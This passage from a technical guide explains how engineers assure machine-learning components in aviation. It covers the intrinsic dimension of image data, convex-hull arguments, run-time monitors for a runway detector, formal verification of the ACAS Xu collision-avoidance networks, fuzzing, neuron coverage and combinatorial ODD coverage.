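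Researchers can estimate this number from distances between images. On a surface of d dimensions, doubling the radius around a point multiplies the number of neighbours by about 2^d. Pope, Zhu and colleagues (2021) used a method based on this idea in *The Intrinsic Dimension of Images and Its Impact on Learning*. They estimated between 26 and 43 dimensions for ImageNet, a large collection of photographs with 150,528 pixel values each. When they tested the method on artificial images generated from ten free numbers, the estimates were about ten.

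Pope and colleagues also trained classifiers on artificial images. The number of examples needed rose with the images' intrinsic dimension, while the number of pixels made little difference. This suggests that the runway detector's data have to cover the range of plausible images rather than every possible combination of pixel values.

Estimates of intrinsic dimension are rough. *A Survey and Comparative Evaluation of Intrinsic Dimension Estimators* (2025) compares methods on 698 grey-scale images of a sculpted face that vary only in camera position (two quantities) and lighting (one). The correct dimension is therefore 3, but the estimates range from 3.5 to 25.7. The images in a dataset also may not lie on a single surface. *Verifying the Union of Manifolds Hypothesis for Image Data* (2022) reports that common image datasets fall into separate pieces of different dimension, roughly one per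 class. An engineer therefore can't determine the surface from the data and test whether a new image lies on it.

### Outside the convex hull

The Safety Critical Systems Club suggests that an algorithm may be better suited to inputs within the convex hull of its training data, the smallest shape without dents that contains all the data, than to inputs outside it. However, almost every new image lies outside the hull in pixel space.

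A new image can fall outside the convex hull of the training images even if it comes from exactly the same source. With 6,410 training images of 65,536 pixels each, the new image has a 1 in 6,411 chance of being the brightest at any given pixel, ignoring ties. On average, it is therefore brighter than every training image at 65,536 / 6,411 ≈ 10 pixels, and one such pixel is enough to put it outside the hull. If the pixels varied independently, only about one new image in 27,500 would have no such pixel.

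*Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation* (Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun, 2021) argues that new points almost never fall in the convex hull of the training data once the data have more than about 100 dimensions. For points spread evenly through a ball in d dimensions, it cites a theorem that about 2^(d/2) / d training points are needed for a new point to be likely to fall in the hull. This is roughly 10^13 points for 100 dimensions and 10^9,859 for 65,536. Images are not spread evenly through a ball, so Balestriero and colleagues also tested real image collections. In one test, they represented each image by a random selection from the 512 numbers a trained network produced for it. With 10 numbers, 90% of the ImageNet test images were in the hull of the training images, but with 30 numbers only 1% were.

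The advice still fails when the data have a low intrinsic dimension, because the surface they lie on is curved. If 1,000 training points lie on a circle, which has only one dimension, their convex hull is a polygon with 1,000 corners. Every new point on the circle lies outside that polygon, although the gap is at most five millionths of the radius if the training points are evenly spaced. Real images behave somewhat like this. *Deep Learning Generalization and the Convex Hull of Training Sets* (2021) reports that test images lie outside the hull but much closer to it than random points do.

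Bonnasse-Gahot (2022), in *Interpolation, extrapolation, and local generalization in common neural networks*, replied that the hull should not be assessed in pixel space. He trained a second network to compress the 128 values in the last internal layer of small image classifiers. Four or eight numbers were enough to preserve the classifier's accuracy, and most test images lay inside the hull in this compressed space. Balestriero and colleagues had already warned that compression can create this impression. They showed that standard methods for drawing the corners of a high-dimensional cube in two dimensions place many corners in the middle, although none lies in the hull of the others. Bonnasse-Gahot's compression did keep the information the classifier needed, but whether a point is inside the hull still depends on the choice of space.

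He also found that closeness to training examples predicted accuracy better than being inside the hull. For the runway detector, a rule that inputs must lie within the hull would reject practically every image if applied to pixels. Engineers can apply the rule to the six quantities of position and attitude, but these don't describe rain, and Christensen and colleagues showed that a hull can enclose large gaps. A rule that inputs must lie close to the training data is better, but it needs a way to measure distance and a limit. The Safety Critical Systems Club warns that a short step in one dimension may matter more than a long one in another.

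### Three kinds of monitor

A *run-time monitor* is software that checks a component during operation and rejects inputs or outputs it classifies as unsafe. Dario and colleagues assign one kind of monitor to each boundary.

An *ODD monitor* compares sensor readings with the written limits. For the runway detector, satellite positioning could supply the glide path angle, and a motion sensor could supply the roll. The rules are short enough to verify, but they cover only what the aircraft measures. Dario and colleagues' data included no weather information, so their monitor checked only position and attitude.

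An *out-of-distribution monitor* looks for inputs unlike the training data. One such monitor computes each image's brightness, colour saturation, entropy (a measure of how varied the pixel values are) and amount of edge detail. It fits a curve to each property's distribution in the training data and rejects an image if any of the four values is too extreme. More elaborate methods compress and reconstruct the image, and treat a poor reconstruction as a sign that the image is unfamiliar.

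An *out-of-model-scope monitor* looks for signs that the model is making an error, so it runs after the model has processed the image. Dario and colleagues recorded the values in the model's last layer for correct detections in training, grouped them and drew a multidimensional box around each group. At run time, the monitor rejects a detection whose values fall outside every box. Other monitors of this kind use the model's confidence score, compare the outputs of several models, or check whether the runway's detected position jumps between frames.

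### The runway experiment

Dario and colleagues fine-tuned YOLOv5-n, a small, fast object detector, on the 6,410 training images. The 2,212 synthetic test images each contained one runway, and some fell outside the ODD. The researchers counted an image as wrong if the model missed the runway or returned a false box. The figures in the first three columns are shares of all test images, and the last column is calculated from them.

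| Monitor | Wrong and rejected | Wrong but accepted | Right but rejected | Errors among accepted images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 20.2% | 0% | 20.2% |
| ODD | 4.6% | 15.6% | 15.9% | 19.6% |
| Out-of-distribution | 4.1% | 16.1% | 15.0% | 19.9% |
| Out-of-model-scope | 4.0% | 16.2% | 6.6% | 18.1% |
| All three | 9.7% | 10.5% | 31.1% | 17.7% |

Together the monitors caught nearly half the errors. Dario and colleagues conclude that the monitors complement each other, since the combined gain nearly matches the sum of the separate gains. That is generous for all three together, which caught 9.7%, while their separate gains add up to 12.7%.

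In the last column, the monitors rejected 41% of the images, yet the model was still wrong on 17.7% of those they accepted, compared with 20.2% of all images without monitors. The errors they caught made up 9.7% of all images, not much more than the 8.2% expected from rejecting 41% at random. Only the out-of-model-scope monitor detected errors clearly better than chance. The ODD monitor is meant instead to enforce the agreed conditions, so it rejects images outside them even when the model would have been right.

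A second test used the degraded versions of the same images, at three levels of severity. Under severe noise, the model was wrong on 81.6% of the images, and the out-of-distribution monitor caught every error, but only because it rejected every image. In severe fog, it rejected 95%, although the model was right on 71%. Under medium frosted blur, the model was wrong on 38.6% of the images and the monitor caught only 6.0%, probably because this blur barely changes the four properties. Adding the out-of-model-scope monitor raised this to 11.2%.

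These results come from one small model, synthetic images and deliberately simple monitors. More sophisticated monitors may perform better, but Dario and colleagues conclude that the availability they achieved is too low for safety-critical use.

### False alarms and misses

Most monitors compute a score and compare it with a threshold. A stricter threshold catches more errors but also rejects more good images. Each false alarm on the runway detector withholds a usable position, and a series of them could force the crew to abandon a landing. Each missed error lets a wrong position through. The right threshold depends on what the aircraft does without the detector, so the monitor's designers can't set it alone.

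The trade-off between catching unfamiliar images and wrongly rejecting familiar ones is harder when unfamiliar images are rare. Suppose one image in 1,000 is unfamiliar, and a monitor catches 95% of these but wrongly rejects 5% of the others. Out of 100,000 images, it correctly rejects 95 and wrongly rejects 4,995, so 98% of its alarms are false. Dario and colleagues consider frequent rejection acceptable for corrupted images because corruption is rare, but that doesn't justify the 31% of images wrongly rejected in the ordinary test.

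Engineers can measure a detector's false alarm rate on ordinary data, but they can't measure its miss rate in the same way because nobody has a representative sample of unfamiliar inputs. *Integrating Testing and Operation-related Quantitative Evidences in Assurance Cases to Argue Safety* (2022) concludes that advanced detectors can be compared on particular data sets, but that these comparisons give no absolute figure for performance in service. Checks on known conditions are easier to quantify. In the paper's example, half of all out-of-scope uses of a car's component happen because the car has left Germany, and a location check detects 99% of those, so that check alone catches 49.5% of all out-of-scope uses if the estimate of one half is sound.

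### When the whole mix of inputs changes

A monitor that checks images one at a time can miss a *distribution shift*, a change in the inputs as a group or in the correct outputs for them. If an airline moves its flights from midday to dusk, each image may resemble something in the training data while the overall error rate rises. To detect this, engineers have to compare many recent images with the training data. If an airport moves the point where landings may begin, the correct box changes but the images hardly do, so engineers can't detect the shift by comparing images alone.

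Operational data can differ statistically from the training data without causing a problem. The Safety Critical Systems Club notes that developers may deliberately add rare cases to the training data, which makes the two datasets differ from the start. It also describes data that are statistically similar but differ in meaning. If a faulty setting mirrored every image from the runway camera, the brightness, saturation, entropy and amount of edges would stay the same. A monitor based on those four properties would accept the images, and the computed position could be on the wrong side of the runway.

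## Can every input the software accepts be tested?

The runway detector accepts about 10^157,826 different images, so nobody can test them all. Other safety-critical components take only a few numbers as input, and engineers can come much closer to testing every input to those.

### A grid over a few inputs

The simplest method is to divide the range of each input into steps and run the component at every combination. Five inputs with 100 steps each give 100^5 = 10^10 combinations, which a computer running a million tests per second finishes in under three hours. With 1,000 steps per input, there are 10^15 combinations, and the same computer takes about 32 years. Seven inputs with 100 steps each take about three years.

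Testing every possible image is infeasible for all but the smallest sizes. There are 256^4 ≈ 4.3 billion possible grey-scale images of 2 by 2 pixels, which the same computer can test in 72 minutes. For 3 by 3 pixels, it would need about 150 million years.

If the inputs are whole numbers, the grid can contain every value, which makes the test complete. Quantities such as distance also take values between the grid points. A computer can represent too many of these to test, because five 32-bit numbers have 2^160 ≈ 1.5 × 10^48 combinations. Each test also needs a correct answer to compare with the output, and a person can't supply ten billion of them.

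### The ACAS Xu networks

ACAS Xu is the version of the ACAS X collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. It gives advice on whether to turn to avoid another aircraft, called the intruder. Its developers first used a table that lists the advice for each combination of sensor measurements. Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) report in *Reluplex* that this table takes up more than 2 GB, which is a concern for certified aircraft hardware. Researchers therefore trained neural networks to reproduce the table's advice in less than 3 MB.

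The advice depends on seven quantities: the distance and direction to the intruder, its heading, the speeds of the two aircraft, the time until they are no longer safely separated in height, and the previous advice. The researchers reduced the time to nine values and the previous advice to five, and trained a separate network for each of the 45 combinations. Each network takes the other five quantities as inputs and computes five scores, for "clear of conflict", weak left, weak right, strong left and strong right. The lowest score determines the advice.

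Each network has 300 internal nodes in six layers. According to *Automated Repair of Neural Networks* (2022), this amounts to about 13,000 parameters, whereas image networks can have many millions.

Earlier certification work had tested the system in 1.5 million simulated encounters. Katz and colleagues considered this insufficient for the networks, because a wrong answer could lie between the tested points. A grid of tests can miss wrong answers in the same way. One important region contains head-on encounters at distances of 1,500 to 1,800 ft, with both aircraft flying so fast that they would meet in less than a second. If engineers choose 100 evenly spaced distances from 0 to 60,760 ft, two neighbouring values are 1,227 and 1,841 ft, so all ten billion tests would miss this region.

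### How a proof covers a whole box

*Formal verification* uses mathematical proof instead of testing separate points. Engineers specify a range for each input, which together define a box, and a condition on the output. A verification tool then tries to prove that the condition holds for every input in the box, or to find a counterexample.

This is possible because the nodes in the ACAS Xu networks follow a simple rule. Each node computes a weighted sum of the values from the previous layer, then passes the sum on if it is positive and passes on zero otherwise. This second step is called ReLU. For example, ReLU(3) = 3 and ReLU(−3) = 0.

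A tiny example network has one input x, between −1 and 1, and two nodes, ReLU(x) and ReLU(−x). The output is their sum, and the requirement is that it never exceeds 1.5. Each node lies between 0 and 1, so the output is at most 2, but this bound is too loose to prove the requirement. The tool then splits the input range at zero. For x from −1 to 0, the first node is always 0, so the output is at most 1. For x from 0 to 1, the second node is always 0, so the output is again at most 1. Together, these two bounds prove the requirement for all of the infinitely many inputs between −1 and 1.

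A tool could check a larger network by going through every combination of nodes that pass on their sum and nodes that pass on zero. For any one combination, the network is a linear formula, which standard methods can check. But a network with 300 such nodes has 2^300 ≈ 2 × 10^90 combinations, too many to check one by one.

Reluplex, Katz and colleagues' tool, avoids most of them. It searches for an input that would violate the requirement, and lets nodes temporarily break the ReLU rule during the search. It then repairs the values one at a time, and splits a node into its two states only after repairing that node five times. Often it had to split only about 10% of the nodes before the rest were settled. It can still be slow in the worst case, because Katz and colleagues proved that the general problem is NP-complete, and no known method solves all such problems quickly.

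### What Reluplex proved

Katz and colleagues checked ten properties, some on many networks and some on only one.

| Property | Networks | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Distant, much slower intruder: the score for "clear of conflict" stays below a fixed limit | 45 | Proved for 41, timed out for 4 |
| Same situation: "clear of conflict" never has the worst score | 36 | Proved for 1, counterexamples for 35 |
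| Intruder straight ahead and approaching: never "clear of conflict" | 42 | Proved for all |
| Intruder straight ahead, moving away more slowly than the aircraft follows: never "clear of conflict" | 42 | Proved for all |
| Four properties about specific advice, such as "strong right" for a near intruder from the left | 1 each | All proved |
| Large vertical separation: never a strong turn | 1 | Timed out |
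| Large vertical separation after "weak left": only "weak left" or "clear of conflict" | 1 | Counterexample |

The counterexamples had two causes. For the 35 networks in the second row, Katz and colleagues concluded that the behaviour was acceptable. These networks tend to repeat the previous advice, so they may prefer a turn even when the intruder is far away, and the property was too strict to allow this. In the last row, the network disagreed with the lookup table, and the developers planned to retrain it. Retraining changes the network's parameters, so the earlier proofs would no longer apply.

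The proofs also cover little of the input space. Only the property about strong turns, which timed out, allowed every direction, heading and speed. The largest box with a proof has about 0.05% of the volume of that property's box, and the box for head-on encounters has about one forty-millionth. Head-on encounters matter far more than their share of the volume suggests, but most inputs still lay outside every proved box. Even inside the boxes, a proof may not fully establish that the network's advice is right. For example, ruling out "clear of conflict" in a head-on encounter doesn't show that the network picks the right turn.

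The networks are also only part of the component. Other software selects which of the 45 to use, including when the remaining time falls between two of the nine values. Engineers must verify that software separately.

### Verification tools in 2025 and 2026

Verification tools have become much faster since 2017, when one of the proofs took about 50 hours. An annual competition compares them on common problems. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports that eight teams took part. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) lists 13 tools.

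The competition still includes the ACAS Xu networks, with 186 checks and a limit of 116 seconds per check. The original runs took from seconds to days, and some never finished. The best tools use a refined version of the method in the tiny example. They compute bounds layer by layer on a graphics processor and split the problem wherever the bounds are too loose.

Verification tools have bugs and can produce wrong proofs, so the organisers deduct 150 points for a wrong answer and give only 10 for a right one. The winner, α,β-CROWN, settled 3,164 problems on the main list and had one result that was wrong or lacked a valid counterexample. Vibecheck, in second place, had no such results, although its developers call it "vibe-coded", a term for software written largely by an AI model from a person's instructions. NeuralSAT, in fourth place, had 94. Ladner and colleagues' long-term goal is for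 every tool to output its proof in a form that other software can check.

Many tools assume exact arithmetic, but the processor that runs the network rounds after each operation. If an output is extremely close to the limit, a tool may prove it safe while the processor computes a violation. Since 2026, the competition has put counterexamples that miss the output limit by no more than 0.0001 into a separate category, where they earn points but can't overturn another tool's proof. An engineer can avoid most of this problem by proving the requirement with a margin larger than the expected rounding error.

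Some problems in the competition cover a whole input domain. One set of nine control tasks, with two to six input variables each, requires a proof that holds for every state within fixed bounds. Ladner and colleagues contrast this with ACAS Xu, where the properties cover only part of the state space.

The largest image network in the competition has 138 million parameters, and the problems set for it cover only whether small pixel changes to a given photograph can alter its answer. The object detector on the list, a much reduced member of the YOLO family, takes images of 52 by 52 pixels.

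Another problem set, for a network that steers a taxiing aircraft from camera images, avoids treating each pixel as a separate input. A second network, placed in front of the first, generates the image from four numbers: the aircraft's sideways position, its heading error and two numbers that represent changes in the surroundings. A tool can then check the pair as one network with four inputs. The same approach would work for the runway detector, but the proof would cover only images that the generator can produce, which might not include images with rain on the lens.

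### A table for the unproved regions

ACAS Xu doesn't need a proof for every input if the aircraft has something else to rely on. The Safety Critical Systems Club describes a design with two channels, one using machine learning and the other using conventional software that is always safe. A simple switch, also conventional software, chooses between them. Much of the evidence for safety can then come from the conventional parts.

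For ACAS Xu, the original table can be the conventional channel. Engineers divide the input space into small boxes and try to prove, for each box, that the network gives advice the table would also give there. In flight, the switch finds the box that contains the current measurements and uses the network if the proof for that box succeeded, or the table if it failed.

The aircraft then needs only the part of the table that covers unproved boxes. If proofs succeeded for 95% of a 2 GB table, about 100 MB would remain, plus the networks and the list of boxes. The design saves little memory if many proofs fail, but failed proofs don't make it less safe, because the aircraft still uses the table for those boxes.

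Proofs are hardest where the table changes from one piece of advice to another, say from weak left to strong left at a certain distance. The network will change at a slightly different distance, so the two disagree in a thin layer around the boundary. Engineers can use the table instead of the network for the boxes in this layer, or accept either advice there if both are safe. The design also assumes that the table is right, since a network proven to agree with the table will repeat any mistakes in it.

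### Finding gaps in test data

Most components have neither a complete proof nor a table, so their developers rely on test data and look for gaps in it. Ashmore and colleagues list several ways to look for gaps in coverage of the input domain. For example, a team might test a collision-avoidance network in 10,000 invented encounters and count them by the intruder's distance and speed.

| Intruder's speed | 0–15,000 ft | 15,000–30,000 ft | 30,000–45,000 ft | 45,000–60,000 ft | Total |
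|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–300 ft/s | 1,100 | 900 | 600 | 400 | 3,000 |
| 300–600 ft/s | 900 | 900 | 700 | 500 | 3,000 |
| 600–900 ft/s | 500 | 700 | 700 | 600 | 2,500 |
| 900–1,200 ft/s | 0 | 20 | 680 | 800 | 1,500 |
| Total | 2,500 | 2,520 | 2,680 | 2,300 | 10,000 |

*Plots of single features* show how often each value of one input occurs, which here corresponds to the totals. Distances are almost evenly spread and every speed band has at least 1,500 encounters, so neither plot shows a problem. They would show if a whole band had no data, for example if no intruder flew faster than 900 ft/s.

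*Ratios of sampling density* compare crowded regions with sparse ones. The fullest cell has 1,100 encounters and the sparsest cell with any data has 20, a ratio of 55 to 1. If the network passes every test, the 1,100 encounters show with 95% confidence that it fails in fewer than about 0.3% of similar cases, while the 20 encounters show only that it fails in fewer than about 14%.

In *regions with a single class*, every sample has the same correct answer. Suppose the right advice was "clear of conflict" in all 2,300 encounters beyond 45,000 ft. A network that always gives this advice at long range would pass them all. The team should then ask whether the correct answer ever changes there. The 35 counterexamples from Reluplex suggest that it may change, because the networks sometimes continue a turn when the intruder is far away. A test set without earlier turns would not show this.

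*Large empty hyper-rectangles* are boxes in the input space that contain no samples. With two features, the box is a rectangle. To find one, an algorithm can start at an empty spot and push each side outwards until that side meets a sample or the edge of the domain. In the table, it would find the corner below 15,000 ft and above 900 ft/s, which covers a sixteenth of the area. If the encounters were spread evenly, about 625 would fall there.

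The team now has to find out why the rectangle is empty. If its combination of distance and speed were impossible, it would need no tests, but fast intruders can come close. The rectangle contains the distances and intruder speeds of the head-on encounters that Katz and colleagues checked. The team can add simulated encounters there.

The result is also useful in service, where Ashmore and colleagues consider it generally appropriate for the system to detect when an input comes from the middle of a large empty box. The Safety Critical Systems Club suggests storing each feature's minimum and maximum and the location of any large empty boxes, then treating inputs outside the range or inside a box as unfamiliar. This would reject an input just above the maximum, perhaps wrongly. Engineers can widen the range a little, but if they do so after every rejection, the range can grow without limit.

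### Why empty boxes lose their meaning

With many features, even good data leave very large boxes empty. For example, a box that spans 90% of the range of every feature can contain none of 10,000 samples spread evenly over the domain.

| Features | Share of the domain inside the box | Samples expected inside |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 81% | 8,100 |
| 10 | 35% | 3,487 |
| 100 | 0.0027% | 0.27 |
| 65,536 | about 10^−2,999 | practically none |

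With two features, an empty box of this size would reveal a serious gap in the data, but with 100 features the box is empty about three times out of four by chance alone. With one feature per pixel, it is almost always empty. In these high-dimensional cases, an empty box is no evidence about the quality of the data.

Collecting more samples doesn't help much. Splitting each feature into just a low and a high half gives about a million boxes for 20 features and about a trillion for 40. With so many boxes, almost every one contains either one sample or none, so density ratios fail too. Single-feature plots are still easy to draw, but engineers can't find out which landings are missing from a plot of the usual brightness of the pixel in row 12, column 40.

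These methods therefore suit components with few inputs. For images, engineers can apply them to a few quantities that describe the scene, such as the distance to the runway, but they then measure coverage of operating conditions, not of all possible images.

### What can be shown for every image?

Some requirements don't depend on what an image shows, and engineers can establish these for every possible image by reasoning about the software.

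One example is the step that subtracts the average brightness and divides by the standard deviation, which fails on an all-black frame. If the developers add 1 to the standard deviation before dividing, the divisor is always at least 1, because a standard deviation is never negative. The numerator always lies between −255 and 255, so the result does too. This proves that no image can cause this NaN error, whereas testing could miss a uniform shade of grey that nobody tried.

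The same reasoning applies inside the network. If a node adds up all 65,536 results with weights between −0.1 and 0.1, its sum can't exceed 65,536 × 255 × 0.1 ≈ 1.7 million in magnitude. A 32-bit floating-point number can hold far larger values, but a 16-bit one can't go beyond 65,504, so developers using it would need a tighter bound or different scaling.

Running time is another such requirement. The Safety Critical Systems Club notes that a neural network applies the same computation to every input, so its longest running time may be no harder to establish than that of conventional software. But if the software after the network compares all candidate boxes with one another, an image that produces thousands of candidates could delay the answer. Capping the number of candidates would remove that risk.

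These proofs show only that the component will produce some output in time and in the right format. Given a photograph of a newspaper, the component could still output a bounding box around a headline with a high confidence score.

### Meaningless images

The component therefore needs a defined response to inputs that make no sense. Before an image reaches the model, checks can reject it for having the wrong size, a pixel format other than 8-bit integers, or an old time stamp. Engineers can test these checks thoroughly because the software has only a few ways to respond.

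The Safety Critical Systems Club lists four possible responses when the source of an input is known to be faulty: reuse the last good input, substitute a fixed safe value, derive the input from another part of the system, or declare the output incorrect. The choice depends on the component. A thermometer reading from three seconds ago is usually still useful, but the runway detector's last good image would give an outdated position, and a fixed image of a runway would be worse. The detector should declare its output invalid so that the aircraft relies on another source.

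Television static in the correct format passes every format check, so either the model must handle it or a monitor must block it. Ashmore and colleagues mention that developers can train a model for such inputs by adding an artificial "unknown" class, also called a dustbin class, with suitable examples. For the runway detector, developers could add images of static, forests and newspaper pages, each labelled with an empty result.

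Such images also make good tests. The Safety Critical Systems Club uses the term *negation* for the idea that a pedestrian detector, for example, should also be tested on images that definitely contain no pedestrian. These tests take little effort because the correct answer is the same for all of them. If the runway detector returns no box for any of 3,000 frames of static, it very likely returns none for at least 99.9% of such frames. But this result applies only to static from the same generator, and a striped car park may be far more likely to cause a false detection.

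### Random and mutated images

Testers of conventional software often feed a program many random inputs and wait for it to crash, a method called *fuzzing*. They don't need to know the correct output, because a crash, a NaN or a missed deadline is always wrong.

Purely random images, however, cover very little of the input space. If every pixel takes a random value from 0 to 255, the average brightness of an image is close to 127.5, with a standard deviation of about 0.3, so practically every image has an average between 126 and 129. Random images would almost certainly not include a dark frame, let alone the all-black one that causes the division by zero.

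Testers therefore start from real images and change, or *mutate*, them. They can set the whole frame to one value, repeat a row, swap the two halves or combine several such changes. If a mutated image causes unusual behaviour, such as a long running time, they keep it and mutate it further. ACT, a tool in the 2026 competition, combines this kind of mutation with formal verification and checks many mutated inputs in parallel.

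Fuzzing can find a crash but can't show that none exists. It is best suited to the parts of the software that no proof covers, such as image decoding and the libraries that run the model.

### Coverage inside the network

Testers of conventional software can also measure how much of the program their tests have run. *Statement coverage* is the share of program statements that ran at least once, and *branch coverage* is the share of decision outcomes that occurred. Aviation software may also need *modified condition/decision coverage* (MC/DC), which requires tests to show that each condition in a decision can by itself change the decision's outcome. Uncovered code is a sign of a missing test or unneeded code.

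These measures are not very informative for a neural network. Its program consists mainly of multiplications and additions that run for every image, so a single test image can cover nearly all the statements. Researchers have therefore proposed measures based on the network's nodes, also called neurons.

*Neuron coverage* is the share of neurons whose value exceeds a chosen threshold for at least one test input. If 850 of a network's 1,000 neurons exceed the threshold at least once, its neuron coverage is 85%.

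High neuron coverage doesn't guarantee that the tests have found the faults. Suppose a small network should compute the size of a number x between −1 and 1 without its sign, but training has produced

ReLU(x) + 2 × ReLU(−x − 0.5).

A test with x = 1 activates the first neuron, and a test with x = −1 activates the second. The network correctly gives 1 in both cases, so the two tests reach 100% neuron coverage without a failure. Yet the network is wrong for every x between −1 and 0. At x = −0.5, for example, it gives 0 instead of 0.5.

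A stricter successor is *k-multisection neuron coverage*. Testers record the range of each neuron's values on the training data, divide it into k equal sections and count how many sections the tests reach. In the example, the second neuron ranges from 0 to 0.5. With k = 4, its second section runs from 0.125 to 0.25, and covering it takes an x between −0.75 and −0.625. A test at x = −0.7 exposes the fault, because the network gives 0.4 instead of 0.7.

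The finer measure succeeds here because the fault appears at intermediate values of one neuron. In larger networks, a fault may depend on several neurons together, so the Safety Critical Systems Club expects more from measures of combinations of neurons than from measures of individual ones. An ACAS Xu network has 44,850 pairs of neurons, each with four on-off combinations, so covering every pair means covering 179,400 combinations. Some of these may be impossible, and a tester can't easily tell which. Covering all 300 neurons together would again mean covering 2^300 combinations.

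Neuron coverage measures can point to behaviour the tests have not exercised, without anyone having to describe the input domain. However, a neuron has no requirement of its own. An untested branch in conventional code usually corresponds to something the program should do, so an engineer can read it and write the missing test. If a neuron has never exceeded its threshold, the engineer doesn't know what kind of image is missing, or whether it matters. The Safety Critical Systems Club's 2022 guidance says that neuron measures may offer helpful insights but are not directly equivalent to statement, branch or MC/DC coverage. It adds that specialised hardware may not give testers easy access to the neurons' values.

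Using coverage as a target also carries a risk. An algorithm can change test images step by step to activate more neurons, but the coverage score does not require the images to remain plausible views of a runway. Static may activate neurons that no image from a landing would. The score then rises because of images the camera will never deliver, and developers may spend time on failures involving those images without making landings safer.

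Whether a generated image is a valid test depends on the domain under test. If a mutated image no longer shows a recognisable runway, it can't test normal operation, and its old label is wrong. It may still be a valid test of the whole input domain, with an empty result as the correct answer. Testers therefore have to check whether each generated image, or each in a sample, could occur in operation and whether its label still applies. Without that check, the number of failures found is as hard to interpret as the coverage score.

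## When is a test set complete for the expected inputs?

Engineers check whether test data are complete for O by comparing them with the conditions in the ODD. They choose parameters, divide the range of each into intervals called *bins*, rule out combinations of bins that can't occur, and count how many of the remaining combinations appear in the test data. By this measure, a test set is complete when all of them appear.

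The count uses the labels of the test images, such as "dusk, wet runway, 2 km away", not their pixels. It also does not reflect how often each condition occurs in operation, which is a matter of representativeness.

### Ten parameters with five values

Suppose the runway detector's ODD has ten parameters: light, direction of the sun, visibility, precipitation, distance to the runway, glide path angle, sideways offset, runway width, runway surface and surrounding land. Each has five values. The runway surface, for example, can be dry, damp, wet, slushy or covered in snow.

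These values form 5^10 = 9,765,625 full combinations. Since each test shows only one of them, 10,000 tests reach at most about 0.1%.

Engineers therefore often count smaller combinations. There are 45 ways to choose two of the ten parameters, each with 5 × 5 = 25 combinations of values, which makes 1,125 pairs. There are 120 ways to choose three parameters, each with 125 combinations, which makes 15,000 triples. A single test contains 45 pairs and 120 triples, so a small test set can cover many of them. The flooded road in San Antonio was a gap in pair coverage, because it combined standing water with a high speed limit.

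Covering every pair takes at least 25 tests, because any two parameters have 25 combinations of values and each test covers only one of them. Covering every triple takes at least 125 tests, because any three parameters have 125 combinations.

With ten parameters, 25 tests are too few to cover all pairs of values. To cover them all, 25 tests would have to include each pair exactly once, so each value would occur in exactly five tests. Any test would then share each of its ten values with four other tests, which makes 40 matches. But there are only 24 other tests, so at least one would share two values with it, and that pair would appear twice.

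Random selection does fairly well too, if all values are equally likely and independent:

| Random tests | Pairs covered | Triples covered | Full combinations covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 64% | 18% | 0.0003% |
| 100 | 98% | 55% | 0.001% |
| 1,000 | practically all | 99.97% | 0.01% |
| 10,000 | practically all | practically all | 0.1% |

Recorded flights can miss rare combinations of conditions. If one landing in 100 takes place at dusk, one in 100 takes place on a snow-covered runway, and the two conditions are independent, one landing in 10,000 has both. A set of 10,000 recorded landings then has a 37% chance of containing no such landing.

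### Ruling out combinations

Some combinations can't occur, such as heavy snowfall with the best visibility. Excluding this pair removes one of the 1,125 pairs, as well as the 40 triples and 390,625 full combinations that contain it.

Excluding a combination by mistake also raises the coverage score. An engineer might rule out a wet runway without precipitation, forgetting that a shower may have just passed. The test set could then reach 100% coverage without any images of a wet runway in dry weather. An assessor therefore has to review the list of exclusions as carefully as the tests.

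In *From High-Dimensional Spaces to Verifiable ODD Coverage for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems*, Stefani, Christensen and colleagues (2026) worked through the whole procedure for VerticalCAS, a collision-avoidance system that advises pilots on climbing and descending. They divided the intruder's relative altitude into 100 bins, each aircraft's vertical speed into 32, and time to closest approach into 60. With nine possible values for the previous advice, this gave 55,296,000 combinations. They then reduced the number to 192,000 by fixing the intruder's vertical speed at a single value, because the intruder flies level in their scenarios, and by leaving out the previous advice.

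Two further rules reduced this number by 60%. One excludes altitudes from which the aircraft can't come dangerously close in the time left. The vertical gap can shrink by at most 3,200 ft per minute, or about 530 ft in ten seconds, so an intruder 1,400 ft higher with ten seconds left is no threat. The other rule excludes encounters in which the aircraft are already moving apart vertically.

The 1.97 million recorded states covered only 2,001 of the 76,416 remaining combinations, or 2.6%. The recordings came from earlier simulations that were not designed for coverage. The procedure also produces a list of the missing combinations, which engineers can turn into new scenarios.

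Two of the exclusions are questionable, although Stefani and colleagues say that none of them discards a safety-relevant combination. One leaves out the previous advice, but Katz and colleagues explained 35 counterexamples in the related ACAS Xu networks by a tendency to repeat that advice. The other leaves out aircraft that are moving apart, which can still collide if the network gives bad advice. For example, if the intruder is 200 ft above a descending aircraft and the network wrongly tells the pilot to climb, a climb of 1,500 ft per minute closes the gap in eight seconds.

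### Combinatorial coverage

*Combinatorial coverage* expresses the count as a share. For combinations of t parameters, Cody, Lanus and colleagues (2022), in *Systematic Training and Testing for Machine Learning Using Combinatorial Interaction Testing*, define it as

CC_t(D) = |D_t| / |U_t|,

where U_t is the set of all valid combinations of t values and D_t is the set of those that appear in the data D. If the runway detector has 1,124 valid pairs and its test data contain 1,012 of them, its pairwise coverage is 90%.

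A second measure compares two data sets with each other. *Set-difference combinatorial coverage* is the share of the combinations in data set T that do not appear in data set S:

SDCC_t(T, S) = |T_t \ S_t| / |T_t|.

Suppose the test data contain 900 pairs, the training data contain 1,000, and 855 appear in both. Then 45 of the 900 test pairs, or 5%, are new to the model, and 145 of the 1,000 training pairs, or 14.5%, never appear in a test. Because the two percentages measure different gaps, a report has to state which set was checked against which.

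Engineers took the idea from conventional software testing. *Active Learning with Combinatorial Coverage* (2023) notes that interactions between a few parameters cause most software failures. Cody and colleagues cite a 2004 study by Kuhn, Wallace and Gallo for the stronger claim that they cause nearly all. It is less clear whether this holds for trained models. A conventional program may contain a faulty line that runs only at dusk on a wet runway, so one test of that combination can reveal the fault. A neural network has no such line and may fail on one image of a wet runway at dusk but succeed on the next.

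### Does coverage predict errors?

Cody and colleagues tested the link on images of handwritten digits. They trained a classifier on 9,000 upright digits and tested it on rotated ones. They described each image by four factors: the digit, whether its shape contains a closed loop, its average brightness (grouped into four bins), and which of 25 regions it falls in on a map. A second network, trained to compress and reconstruct upright digits, produced the map by placing similar images near each other.

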